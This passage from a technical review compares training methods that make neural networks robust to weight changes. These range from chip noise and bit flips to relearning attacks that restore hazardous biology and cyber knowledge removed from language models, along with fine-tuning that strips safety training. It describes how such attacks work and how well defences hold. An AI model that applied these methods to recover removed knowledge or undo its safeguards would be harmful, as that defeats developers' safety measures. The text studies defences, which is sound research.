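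### Simulated analogue chips

The errors in real memory cells depend on the stored value in more complicated ways. Jacobson and colleagues therefore ran their CIFAR-100 networks in CrossSim, a simulator of analogue chips. They used error models for resistive memory (RRAM), which stores a weight as the resistance of a cell, and SONOS flash, which stores it as trapped electric charge.

| Training method | RRAM | SONOS |
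|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.61 | 79.31 |
| SAM, best constant radius | 68.42 | 80.28 |
| SAM, quadratic schedule | 66.16 | 80.84 |
| RWP, best constant noise | 73.96 | 78.95 |
| RWP, quadratic schedule | 74.33 | 78.89 |

The SONOS results are weak evidence about weight robustness because ordinary training scored 79.31% both on the simulated chip and without any noise, which left no damage for the other methods to prevent. SAM came first because its accuracy without noise is higher. On RRAM, where the errors were about ten times as large, RWP beat ordinary training by more than eight points and SAM by more than five. The quadratic schedule made SAM worse on RRAM, although it had helped against strong Gaussian noise.

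RWP appears to have an advantage in these tests because its training noise can have the same distribution as the noise in use. Jacobson and colleagues checked how much this matters by testing with Laplace noise, which produces more very small and very large errors than Gaussian noise. At the strongest noise level, RWP scored 68.27% when trained with Laplace noise and 68.00% when trained with Gaussian noise, while SAM scored 62.25%. Matching the exact shape of the noise therefore matters little, which is encouraging for anyone training one network for many slightly different chips.

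Mordido, Henwood and colleagues (2022), in *SAMSON*, wanted to avoid noise models altogether. They adapted SAM to the way analogue chips store weights. Such a chip typically maps the largest weight in a layer to the highest conductance, so the size of a weight matters relative to that maximum. Their perturbation is

ε = ρ s²g / ‖s g‖₂, with s = |w| / M

where the multiplications apply to each weight separately and M is the layer's largest absolute weight. A second version uses the length of the layer's weight vector for M. Adaptive SAM is the same formula without the division by M. The division allows the largest weight in every layer to move by the same amount, whatever the layer's scale. But it also brings back the rescaling problem, because multiplying a whole layer by 10 no longer increases the allowed movement tenfold.

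Mordido and colleagues multiplied each weight by a random number with mean 1 and a standard deviation of up to 0.4, so a weight of zero had no error. In Jacobson and colleagues' tests, a weight of zero had as much noise as the largest weight in its filter. Noise levels from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

Mordido and colleagues tested VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Networks trained with SAM, adaptive SAM or SAMSON all withstood the noise better than those trained ordinarily, with SAMSON generally the best of the three and SAM the worst. The differences were small on ImageNet, where each method fine-tuned the same trained network for only ten epochs. In a simulation based on measurements of a million phase-change memory cells, SAMSON training also preserved the most accuracy one year after programming.

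Limiting the weights to a small range, such as −0.2 to 0.2, made the sharpness-aware networks much more robust but somewhat less accurate without noise. Mordido and colleagues present this combination as an alternative to training with noise. Their evidence is limited because they trained the noise baseline at only one noise level, about 3.8% of the layer's largest weight, and tested it with a different kind of noise. Training with more noise might have worked better, as it did for Jacobson and colleagues.

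Mordido and colleagues also found that sharpness predicts weight robustness, although it predicts accuracy on unseen data poorly. Networks with lower sharpness, measured with SAMSON's perturbation, lost less accuracy when the noise rose from zero to 0.4. The correlation was strong among networks that used the same technique, such as limiting the weights, so sharpness may mislead comparisons between networks with and without such a limit.

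Büchel, Faber and Muir (2021) provide the second example of the reversal in *Network insensitivity to parameter noise via adversarial regularization*. They studied mismatch, the variation between devices that makes each chip run a slightly different network. On three tasks, they compared their own adversarial method with ordinary training, random weight noise, dropout and a version of AWP that perturbs only the weights, not the inputs. On the image task, AWP was the best method at a mismatch of 0.1 but did worse than random weight noise at 0.3 and above. Without perturbed inputs, AWP is almost the same as SAM, so this result supports Jacobson and colleagues' finding under a different kind of noise.

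### Flipped bits

Lowering a digital chip's voltage saves energy, because power falls with the square of the voltage, but the rate of bit errors in its memory rises exponentially. According to Stutz and colleagues, a network that tolerated errors in 1% of its bits could reduce the memory's energy use by roughly 30%. Common error-correcting codes can repair only one error per word of memory, and at a 1% error rate about 13.5% of 64-bit words would contain two or more.

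Bit errors differ greatly from Gaussian noise. If each bit of an 8-bit weight has a 1% chance of flipping, about 92% of the weights do not change. Most of the others change only slightly, but a flip in the highest bit moves a weight by half of the available range. Stutz and colleagues found bit errors much more harmful than the rounding that produced the 8-bit weights.

Stutz and colleagues combined three defences. The first is the choice of rounding scheme, which strongly affected robustness even when accuracy without errors stayed the same. The second is weight clipping, which keeps every weight within a small range during training. Reducing the range from ±1 to ±0.1 cuts the largest possible error from 1 to 0.1, but the weights are also smaller, so an error is just as large relative to the range. They attribute the benefit to redundancy, because a network without large weights has to rely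 on many small ones.

Their third defence, random bit error training (RandBET), is a form of RWP that flips random bits during training, with a distribution that matches faulty memory. With all three defences, 8-bit networks on CIFAR-10 could run at a voltage that saved about 20% of the energy, while test error rose by less than 0.8 percentage points. For 4-bit networks, the saving was about 30% and the increase was less than two points.

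Earlier methods measured the faulty cells on a particular chip and trained the network to tolerate them. Stutz and colleagues found that these networks did not remain accurate on other chips or at other voltages, whereas networks trained with random bit flips did. This fits the results with Laplace noise. If a network will run on many devices, training it with varied noise is more useful than reproducing one device's errors exactly.

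An attacker who chooses which bits to flip can do much more damage than random errors. To find harmful flips, Stutz and colleagues change the weights in the direction that raises the loss, then limit the change to a fixed total number of flipped bits and at most one per weight. In adversarial bit error training (AdvBET), they train the network against these attacks. Up to 320 chosen flips raised the test error of an undefended CIFAR-10 network above 90%, which is no better than guessing. Their defences reduced the error under attack to 26.22%.

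Weight clipping and RandBET alone gave surprisingly strong protection against adversarially chosen bit flips, although AdvBET improved on both. Training with random errors can therefore help against worst-case changes when the possible changes are few and bounded. These defences depend on storing weights as integers within a fixed range, so they would not protect against the exponent flips in bfloat16 that Ko and colleagues studied.

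### Worst-case changes to every weight

Tsai and colleagues found that training a four-layer MNIST network against worst-case weight changes was not effective. Their attack could change every weight by up to a fixed amount, using up to 200 gradient-ascent steps. They point out that such training is difficult partly because the attack and the training change the same weights, whereas in ordinary adversarial training the attack changes the inputs.

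AdvBET worked despite the same difficulty, so the set of allowed changes probably matters. AdvBET's attacker could flip only a few hundred bits, while Tsai and colleagues' attacker could move every weight at once. SAM also avoids the hardest version of the problem by taking one short step within a ball.

Tsai and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the damage instead of searching for the worst case. If every weight going into a unit changes by up to ρ, the unit's output changes by at most ρ times the sum of the absolute values of its inputs. For example, if that sum is 20 and ρ is 0.01, the change is at most 0.2. The next layer can multiply this by at most the largest sum of absolute weights going into any of its units. If that largest sum is 3, the change of 0.2 grows to at most 0.6. Following the errors from every layer to the output gives a limit on how far the class margin can fall.

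The training loss adds the limit on the fall in margin and a penalty on large weights to the ordinary loss. With the best settings, the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength was about twice that of an ordinary network. Rounding the weights to 2 bits reduced accuracy by a third as much as in an ordinary network. Training took about as long as usual.

The limit may become useless in a very deep network because it multiplies a factor for each layer. With a factor of 3 in each of 50 layers, the limit on how much an early error could grow would be more than 10²³, even if real errors mostly cancelled out. Tsai and colleagues saw similar benefits in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, but that is a small test compared with modern models.

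### Rounding and the missing comparison

Rounding can be placed roughly on Jacobson and colleagues' noise scale. Suppose an evenly spaced grid covers the range from −M to M, where M is the largest weight in a filter. With b bits, the grid points lie 2M/(2ᵇ − 1) apart. If the rounding errors are spread evenly, their standard deviation is that distance divided by √12:

| Precision | Standard deviation, as a fraction of the largest weight |
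|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.002 |
| 6 bits | 0.009 |
| 5 bits | 0.019 |
| 4 bits | 0.038 |
| 3 bits | 0.082 |

By this estimate, 8-bit rounding is too weak to matter much. Four-bit rounding falls between 0.03 and 0.05, where RWP overtook SAM on CIFAR-100, so neither method should have a clear advantage. At 3 bits, RWP should be better. But these predictions need testing, because rounding errors are fixed rather than random, and many rounding schemes use finer grids or treat outlying weights separately.

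Existing rounding experiments do not test them. Yang and colleagues' HERO study came closest to a full comparison. It tested the ℓ1 gradient penalty and the use of gradients at shifted weights, as in SAM, but did not include a network trained with RWP. For language models, the main evidence is the OLMo-2-1B experiment, which compared late SAM with AdamW.

The table shows which methods each study tested under weight changes. "Worst-case" includes SAM, AWP and other training against harmful weight changes.

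| Study | Weight change | Worst-case training | Random perturbation | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson and colleagues | Gaussian and Laplace noise, simulated chips | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mordido and colleagues | Proportional noise, simulated chips | Yes | Yes | No |
| Büchel, Faber and Muir | Device mismatch | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stutz and colleagues | Random and chosen bit flips | Yes | Yes | No |
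| Tsai and colleagues | Worst-case changes, 2-bit rounding | Yes | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Rounding | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Rounding | No | No | Yes |

There is some theoretical reason to expect a gradient penalty to do worse than RWP against random noise. The average damage from such noise depends on the Hessian's trace, which RWP penalises directly. A gradient penalty penalises the trace only indirectly, and this effect weakens as the network comes to fit every training example.

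## Tests against further training that restores removed knowledge

Unlike noise or rounding, an attacker changes a language model's weights on purpose, by training it a little further to recover knowledge that its developer removed. SAM slows this recovery, and in a direct comparison on one model it protected better than a gradient penalty. In later tests with much longer training, attackers often recovered nearly all of the knowledge despite SAM.

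### Unlearning and relearning attacks

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge, such as private data, copyrighted text or hazardous biology, and keeps the rest. Retraining without the unwanted data would be more reliable, but it takes far too much computation for a large model. Developers instead collect a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set of other text. They then minimise

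L_f(w) + c L_r(w)

The forget loss L_f is high when the model still has the unwanted knowledge. The retain loss L_r is the ordinary loss on the retain set, and c sets the balance between the two.

Unlearning methods differ mainly in their forget loss. GradDiff (gradient difference) trains the model to predict the forget set badly. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of each forget text relative to the original model, making smaller updates as that probability falls. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's hidden states, the signals passing between its layers, towards a random vector when the input is forget text.

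In a relearning attack, someone trains the unlearned model briefly on a small part of the forget set. This requires access to the weights, so it mainly threatens models that anyone can download. Fine-tuning on unrelated data, such as school maths problems, can also restore the knowledge, even if nobody intends it.

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. A model that knows nothing about the subject should get about 25% right.

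### SAM on the forget loss

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat the attacker's update as a weight perturbation δ and train against the worst one:

minimise over w: the maximum of L_f(w + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ, plus c L_r(w)

The worst δ is the small weight change that restores the most unwanted knowledge. Each training step adds SAM's gradient for the forget loss to c times the retain gradient at the original weights, then uses the sum to update the model. This takes three gradient computations instead of two, so SAM adds about 50% to the computation needed for unlearning.

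With NPO, SAM's perturbation can match the attacker's first step exactly. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give a formula for NPO's loss. For a text with probability p under the current model and p₀ under the original, it is equivalent to

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a small constant. The gradient of this loss is s∇log p, with s = 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β). An attacker who trains on the same text by plain gradient descent also moves the weights along ∇log p.

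The factor s gives SAM an advantage over a gradient penalty. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the model forgets. With β = 0.05 and a passage of 500 tokens (words or parts of words), lowering each token's probability by about 11% reduces s to about 0.1. A penalty on the norm of the forget gradient then shrinks tenfold, although the attacker's loss may be as steep as before. SAM divides the gradient by its length, which cancels s, so its perturbation stays the same size.

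### The comparison on Zephyr-7B

Fan and colleagues removed biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about 7 billion weights, using NPO alone and NPO with five additions:

- SAM, with ρ = 0.01.
- Random smoothing, a form of random weight perturbation that averages over three noise draws.
- A penalty on the norm of the forget gradient.
- Curvature regularisation, which penalises the difference between the forget gradients at two nearby points.
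- Weight averaging, which averages the weights from several steps near the end of training.

The score is one minus accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, so a higher score means better forgetting. Each result after an attack is an average over five random choices of relearning samples. The general knowledge score is accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, before any attack.

| Method | General knowledge | Before the attack | 20 samples, 1 epoch | 20 samples, 3 epochs | 60 samples, 1 epoch |
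|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Curvature regularisation | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Random smoothing | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Weight averaging | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| SAM | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, measured a score of 0.36 for Zephyr-7B-beta before unlearning. Three epochs on 20 samples therefore undid about 97% of the forgetting with NPO alone, 81% with the gradient penalty and 39% with SAM. One epoch on 60 samples undid 76% even with SAM, and SAM's lead over the gradient penalty was only 0.02. The published results omit the spread across the five trials, so this gap may be noise.

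Unlearning had also badly damaged all six models before the attack. It lowered their accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 12 to 17 percentage points from Zephyr's original 0.58.

The comparison between SAM and the gradient penalty is not fully controlled. To first order, the two methods match when the penalty coefficient λ equals ρ, but Fan and colleagues tried ρ from 0.001 to 0.1 and penalty coefficients from 1 to 10. If the coefficient multiplies the gradient norm, as in their formula, the penalty was at least 100 times as strong as the one equivalent to SAM at ρ = 0.01. They also do not say whether they used double backpropagation or finite differences. Zephyr uses a smooth activation function, so ReLU's missing second derivative does not explain the penalty's weaker result.

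SAM's results depend on ρ. Fan and colleagues varied it on the Books part of MUSE, a benchmark in which the model has to forget the Harry Potter novels. All the models scored zero on both measures of forgotten material before the attack. Afterwards, lower is better in the last two columns:

| Training | Retained knowledge | Verbatim recall after the attack | Knowledge of the books after the attack |
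|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 34.7 | 67.5 | 45.3 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.001 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 42.5 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.01 | 35.5 | 58.4 | 38.3 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 23.9 | 53.0 | 40.5 |

The model with the largest radius also scored zero before the attack, but its retained knowledge fell by about a third. These figures don't support the paper's claim that the largest radius prevented the model from forgetting effectively.

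SAM also helped other unlearning methods, but by very different amounts. After three epochs of further training on 20 samples, GradDiff scored 0.53 with SAM and 0.36 without it, while RMU scored 0.41 with SAM and 0.36 without it. Fan and colleagues attribute the small gain for RMU to its updating only layers 5 to 7 of the model's 32, while the attacker can change all of them. Perturbing layers 1 to 7 during training protected the RMU model better than perturbing only layers 5 to 7.

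### Does the attack stay within the radius?

The min-max objective covers only weight changes of length up to ρ, and a real attack almost certainly goes further. Fan and colleagues do not report how far their attacks moved the weights, but the distance can be roughly estimated. Optimisers such as AdamW initially move each weight by about the learning rate at every step. The lowest learning rate Fan and colleagues tried for unlearning with NPO was 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. At that rate, a single step on 7 billion weights has a length of about 0.2, which is 20 times SAM's radius ρ. SAM's protection must therefore extend well beyond ρ, and the objective does not explain why.

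An attack's success also depends on more than how far it moves the weights. SAM's score was 0.59 after three epochs on 20 samples and 0.45 after one epoch on 60 samples. Both attacks process the same number of examples, so with the same batch size and learning rate they should move the weights by roughly similar distances. More varied data seems to give the attacker a better direction.

The evidence that flatness causes the protection is also indirect. Fan and colleagues plotted the loss on the forget set along two random directions in weight space and found that all five additions made it smoother. But an attacker does not move in a random direction, and random smoothing gave almost no protection after three epochs even though it also made the loss smoother. Fan and colleagues also argue that training with SAM drives the curvature along the forget gradient to zero. To first order, however,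 convergence only requires the forget gradient, ρHu and the weighted retain gradient to cancel, where H is the Hessian of the forget loss and u is the direction of its gradient, so the curvature can still be large.

Even if flatness does slow relearning, a patient attacker can train for longer. Xiao and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the original weights are a minimum of the attacker's loss and unlearning has moved the model away from them. Along a direction with curvature h, gradient descent with learning rate η leaves this share of the displacement after T steps:

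(1 − ηh)^T

With η = 0.01, about 37% remains after 100 steps if h is 1, and 90% if h is 0.1. After 1,000 steps, almost nothing remains if h is 1, and 37% if h is 0.1. Lower curvature therefore delays recovery but doesn't prevent it. Also, h is the curvature of the attacker's loss, whereas SAM flattens the forget loss around the unlearned weights. The two curvatures may differ considerably.

### Longer attacks

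Xiao and colleagues ran a much longer attack on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They made the model unlearn a set of facts, then trained it on 80% of them for up to 100 epochs and tested it on the other 20%. Because the attack data did not contain the tested facts, any recovery came mostly from knowledge still in the weights. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the correct answer at the attack's most successful point. Lower is better, and the original model scored 64.0 on biology and 57.6 on cybersecurity.

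| Unlearning method | Biology, without SAM | Biology, with SAM | Cybersecurity, without SAM | Cybersecurity, with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 66.7 | 61.9 | 57.1 | 57.7 |
| RMU | 49.8 | 49.0 | 54.6 | 53.5 |
| RMU with CIR | 47.6 | 33.0 | 50.5 | 49.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 29.7 | 31.4 | 37.2 | 28.5 |

MLP Breaking makes the outputs of some of the model's layers differ from their original outputs. CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) removes from each update the directions that many texts share. Relearning restores these directions most easily.

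NPO with SAM, the best combination in the Zephyr experiments, gave almost no protection here. The model's biology score ended 2 points below the original model's, and its cybersecurity score recovered completely. The choice of unlearning method mattered far more than SAM did.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that SAM's benefits are limited and inconsistent. That conclusion is fair for NPO and plain RMU, but SAM helped in two of the four tests with CIR. On cybersecurity, MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM scored 28.5, better than the 31.6 for their own method. Their method confines unlearning to the directions in which the hidden states vary least. They leave the SAM results out of their main table. The full table also appears to contain a copying error, since the five figures for plain MLP Breaking with SAM are identical on two datasets.

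*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) also found that SAM weakened under longer attacks. It removed Korean, or multiplication and division, from specially trained models, and the SAM-trained models' resistance to relearning fell markedly between 40 and 500 steps. The paper's alternative, UNDO, changes the weights much more and keeps the change. In the main comparison, it shrinks every weight of an unlearned model to 40% of its value and adds a little random noise, then repairs the model by training it to reproduce its earlier outputs. UNDO resisted relearning much better than SAM on both tasks. On WMDP, with Gemma-2-2B, it did not clearly outperform the other methods and scored almost five points lower on MMLU, perhaps because the repair used too little data.

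A low score after an attack can also mean that the model has stopped working. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) reports that a model trained using NPO with SAM can lose nearly all the knowledge it was meant to keep if unlearning continues too long, and that a similar collapse occurred during relearning. The general-knowledge scores in the Zephyr comparison were measured before the attack, so they don't show whether the models still worked after it.

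Comparisons are also harder when the models had forgotten different amounts before the attack. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), NPO with SAM scored 0.620 before a relearning attack and 0.447 after it, while NPO alone scored 0.313 and 0.302 (lower is better). The SAM model had forgotten less to begin with, so its higher score after the attack is not clear evidence that SAM failed.

### Hallucinations in image models

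Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, applied the same idea to models that describe images, to stop them hallucinating objects that are not in the picture. Their method, SARE, perturbs the weights to bring the hallucinations back and computes the unlearning gradient at the perturbed weights. It computes the gradients for normal captions at the original weights. They compared SARE with EFUF, an existing unlearning method that does not perturb the weights. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an object that is not in the picture.

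| Model and method | Before the attack | After relearning on 140 samples | After ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, EFUF | 41.8 | 48.9 | 48.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, SARE | 34.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B, EFUF | 43.6 | 59.1 | 58.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B, SARE | 37.3 | 45.8 | 47.2 |

Without unlearning, the rates were 49.4% for LLaVA and 69.6% for mPLUG-Owl. Relearning undid nearly all of EFUF's improvement on LLaVA and almost none of SARE's. On mPLUG-Owl, it undid about 60% of EFUF's improvement and 26% of SARE's. The fine-tuning trained small added sets of weights on about 10,000 samples, so SARE's advantage extended beyond the shortest attacks.

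Fang and colleagues attribute these results to a flatter loss, but they did not measure sharpness because of the computation it would take. They used resistance to relearning as a stand-in, so they could not tell whether flatness was the cause. They also did not test a gradient penalty. Each SARE step took 7% longer than an EFUF step, because SARE reuses the processed images and trains a small part of the model.

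### Penalties that use unrelated data

Wang and colleagues developed a penalty against accidental recovery during fine-tuning. Their method, invariant unlearning (ILU), imagines multiplying the model's outputs by a number m, which always equals 1. It adds the squared derivative of the loss on some unrelated task with respect to m:

L_f(w) + c L_r(w) + λ(∂L_task/∂m)², at m = 1

This is a gradient penalty only in a narrow sense. It measures whether scaling all the outputs up or down would improve the model's performance on the task. The derivative with respect to this scaling can be zero even when the gradient with respect to the weights is large.

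ILU nevertheless worked well in the researchers' tests. They trained with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and then fine-tuned the models on six tasks, five of which ILU had not used. For Zephyr unlearned with RMU, ILU raised the average forgetting score from 0.42 to 0.65. Penalising the derivative on the forget set itself worked less well, and they attribute this to a conflict with the unlearning objective.

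SAM did better than ILU when the attacker trained on the forget set. These are the scores for Zephyr before and after one epoch on 60 samples:

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| NPO with ILU | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| RMU with ILU | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| RMU with SAM | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The score of 0.60 for RMU with SAM is hard to reconcile with the 0.40 that Fan and colleagues reported for the same model, number of samples and number of epochs, especially as the two papers share several authors. Different training settings or a different learning rate in the attack could explain the gap, and either would mean that SAM's protection depends heavily on such details.

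A model that resists one kind of further training may not resist another. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), RMU resisted fine-tuning on three unrelated tasks better than NPO did, but resisted relearning on the forget data less well. RMU also kept more of its forgetting when the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits, so the rounding test and the relearning attack rank the two methods in opposite orders.

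### Training against simulated attacks

Some methods replace SAM's single step with a more realistic attack. TAR (tamper-resistant safeguards), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates whole fine-tuning runs during training and adjusts the starting weights so that these runs fail. It is a form of worst-case weight perturbation, but its perturbations come from fine-tuning and may move the weights far outside the ball that SAM searches.

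Booster, which Tiansheng Huang and colleagues also introduced in 2024, is closer to a gradient penalty. It protects a model's safety training by penalising how much one normalised step of harmful training would reduce the harmful loss L_h. For a step of length r, this reduction is

L_h(w) − L_h(w − ru) ≈ r‖∇L_h‖₂ − ½r² uᵀH_h u

where u is the direction of the harmful gradient and H_h is the Hessian of L_h. The first term is a gradient penalty. The second has the opposite sign from the curvature term in SAM, because high curvature makes a downhill step less useful to the attacker. If the algorithm treats u as a constant, the penalty's gradient is the difference between the gradients at w and at a point downhill, the same backward difference that Karakida and colleagues tested on image classifiers.

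Vaccine, an earlier method by the same group, perturbs the hidden states instead of the weights during safety training. Latent adversarial training (LAT) does the same. Reproducing such a perturbation by changing the weights would take a different change for each example, as it would for a change to the model's inputs. These methods therefore belong to neither family, although they may still give some robustness to weight changes.

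Wang and colleagues compared TAR, LAT and ILU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The scores are averages over the six fine-tuning tasks and over three points during each run, so a method gets some credit for slowing recovery. The original model scored 0.29 under the same fine-tuning.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.61 | 15 |
| LAT | 0.72 | 0.64 | 21 |
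| TAR | 0.72 | 0.70 | 7,442 |
| NPO with ILU | 0.73 | 0.70 | 118 |

TAR and ILU protected equally well against further training, but TAR took 124 hours and ILU took two. The comparison favours ILU, which trained on one of the six tasks. The comparison also left out SAM and any attack on the forget set. TAR's simulated attacks might be worth the extra time against someone deliberately trying to recover the knowledge.
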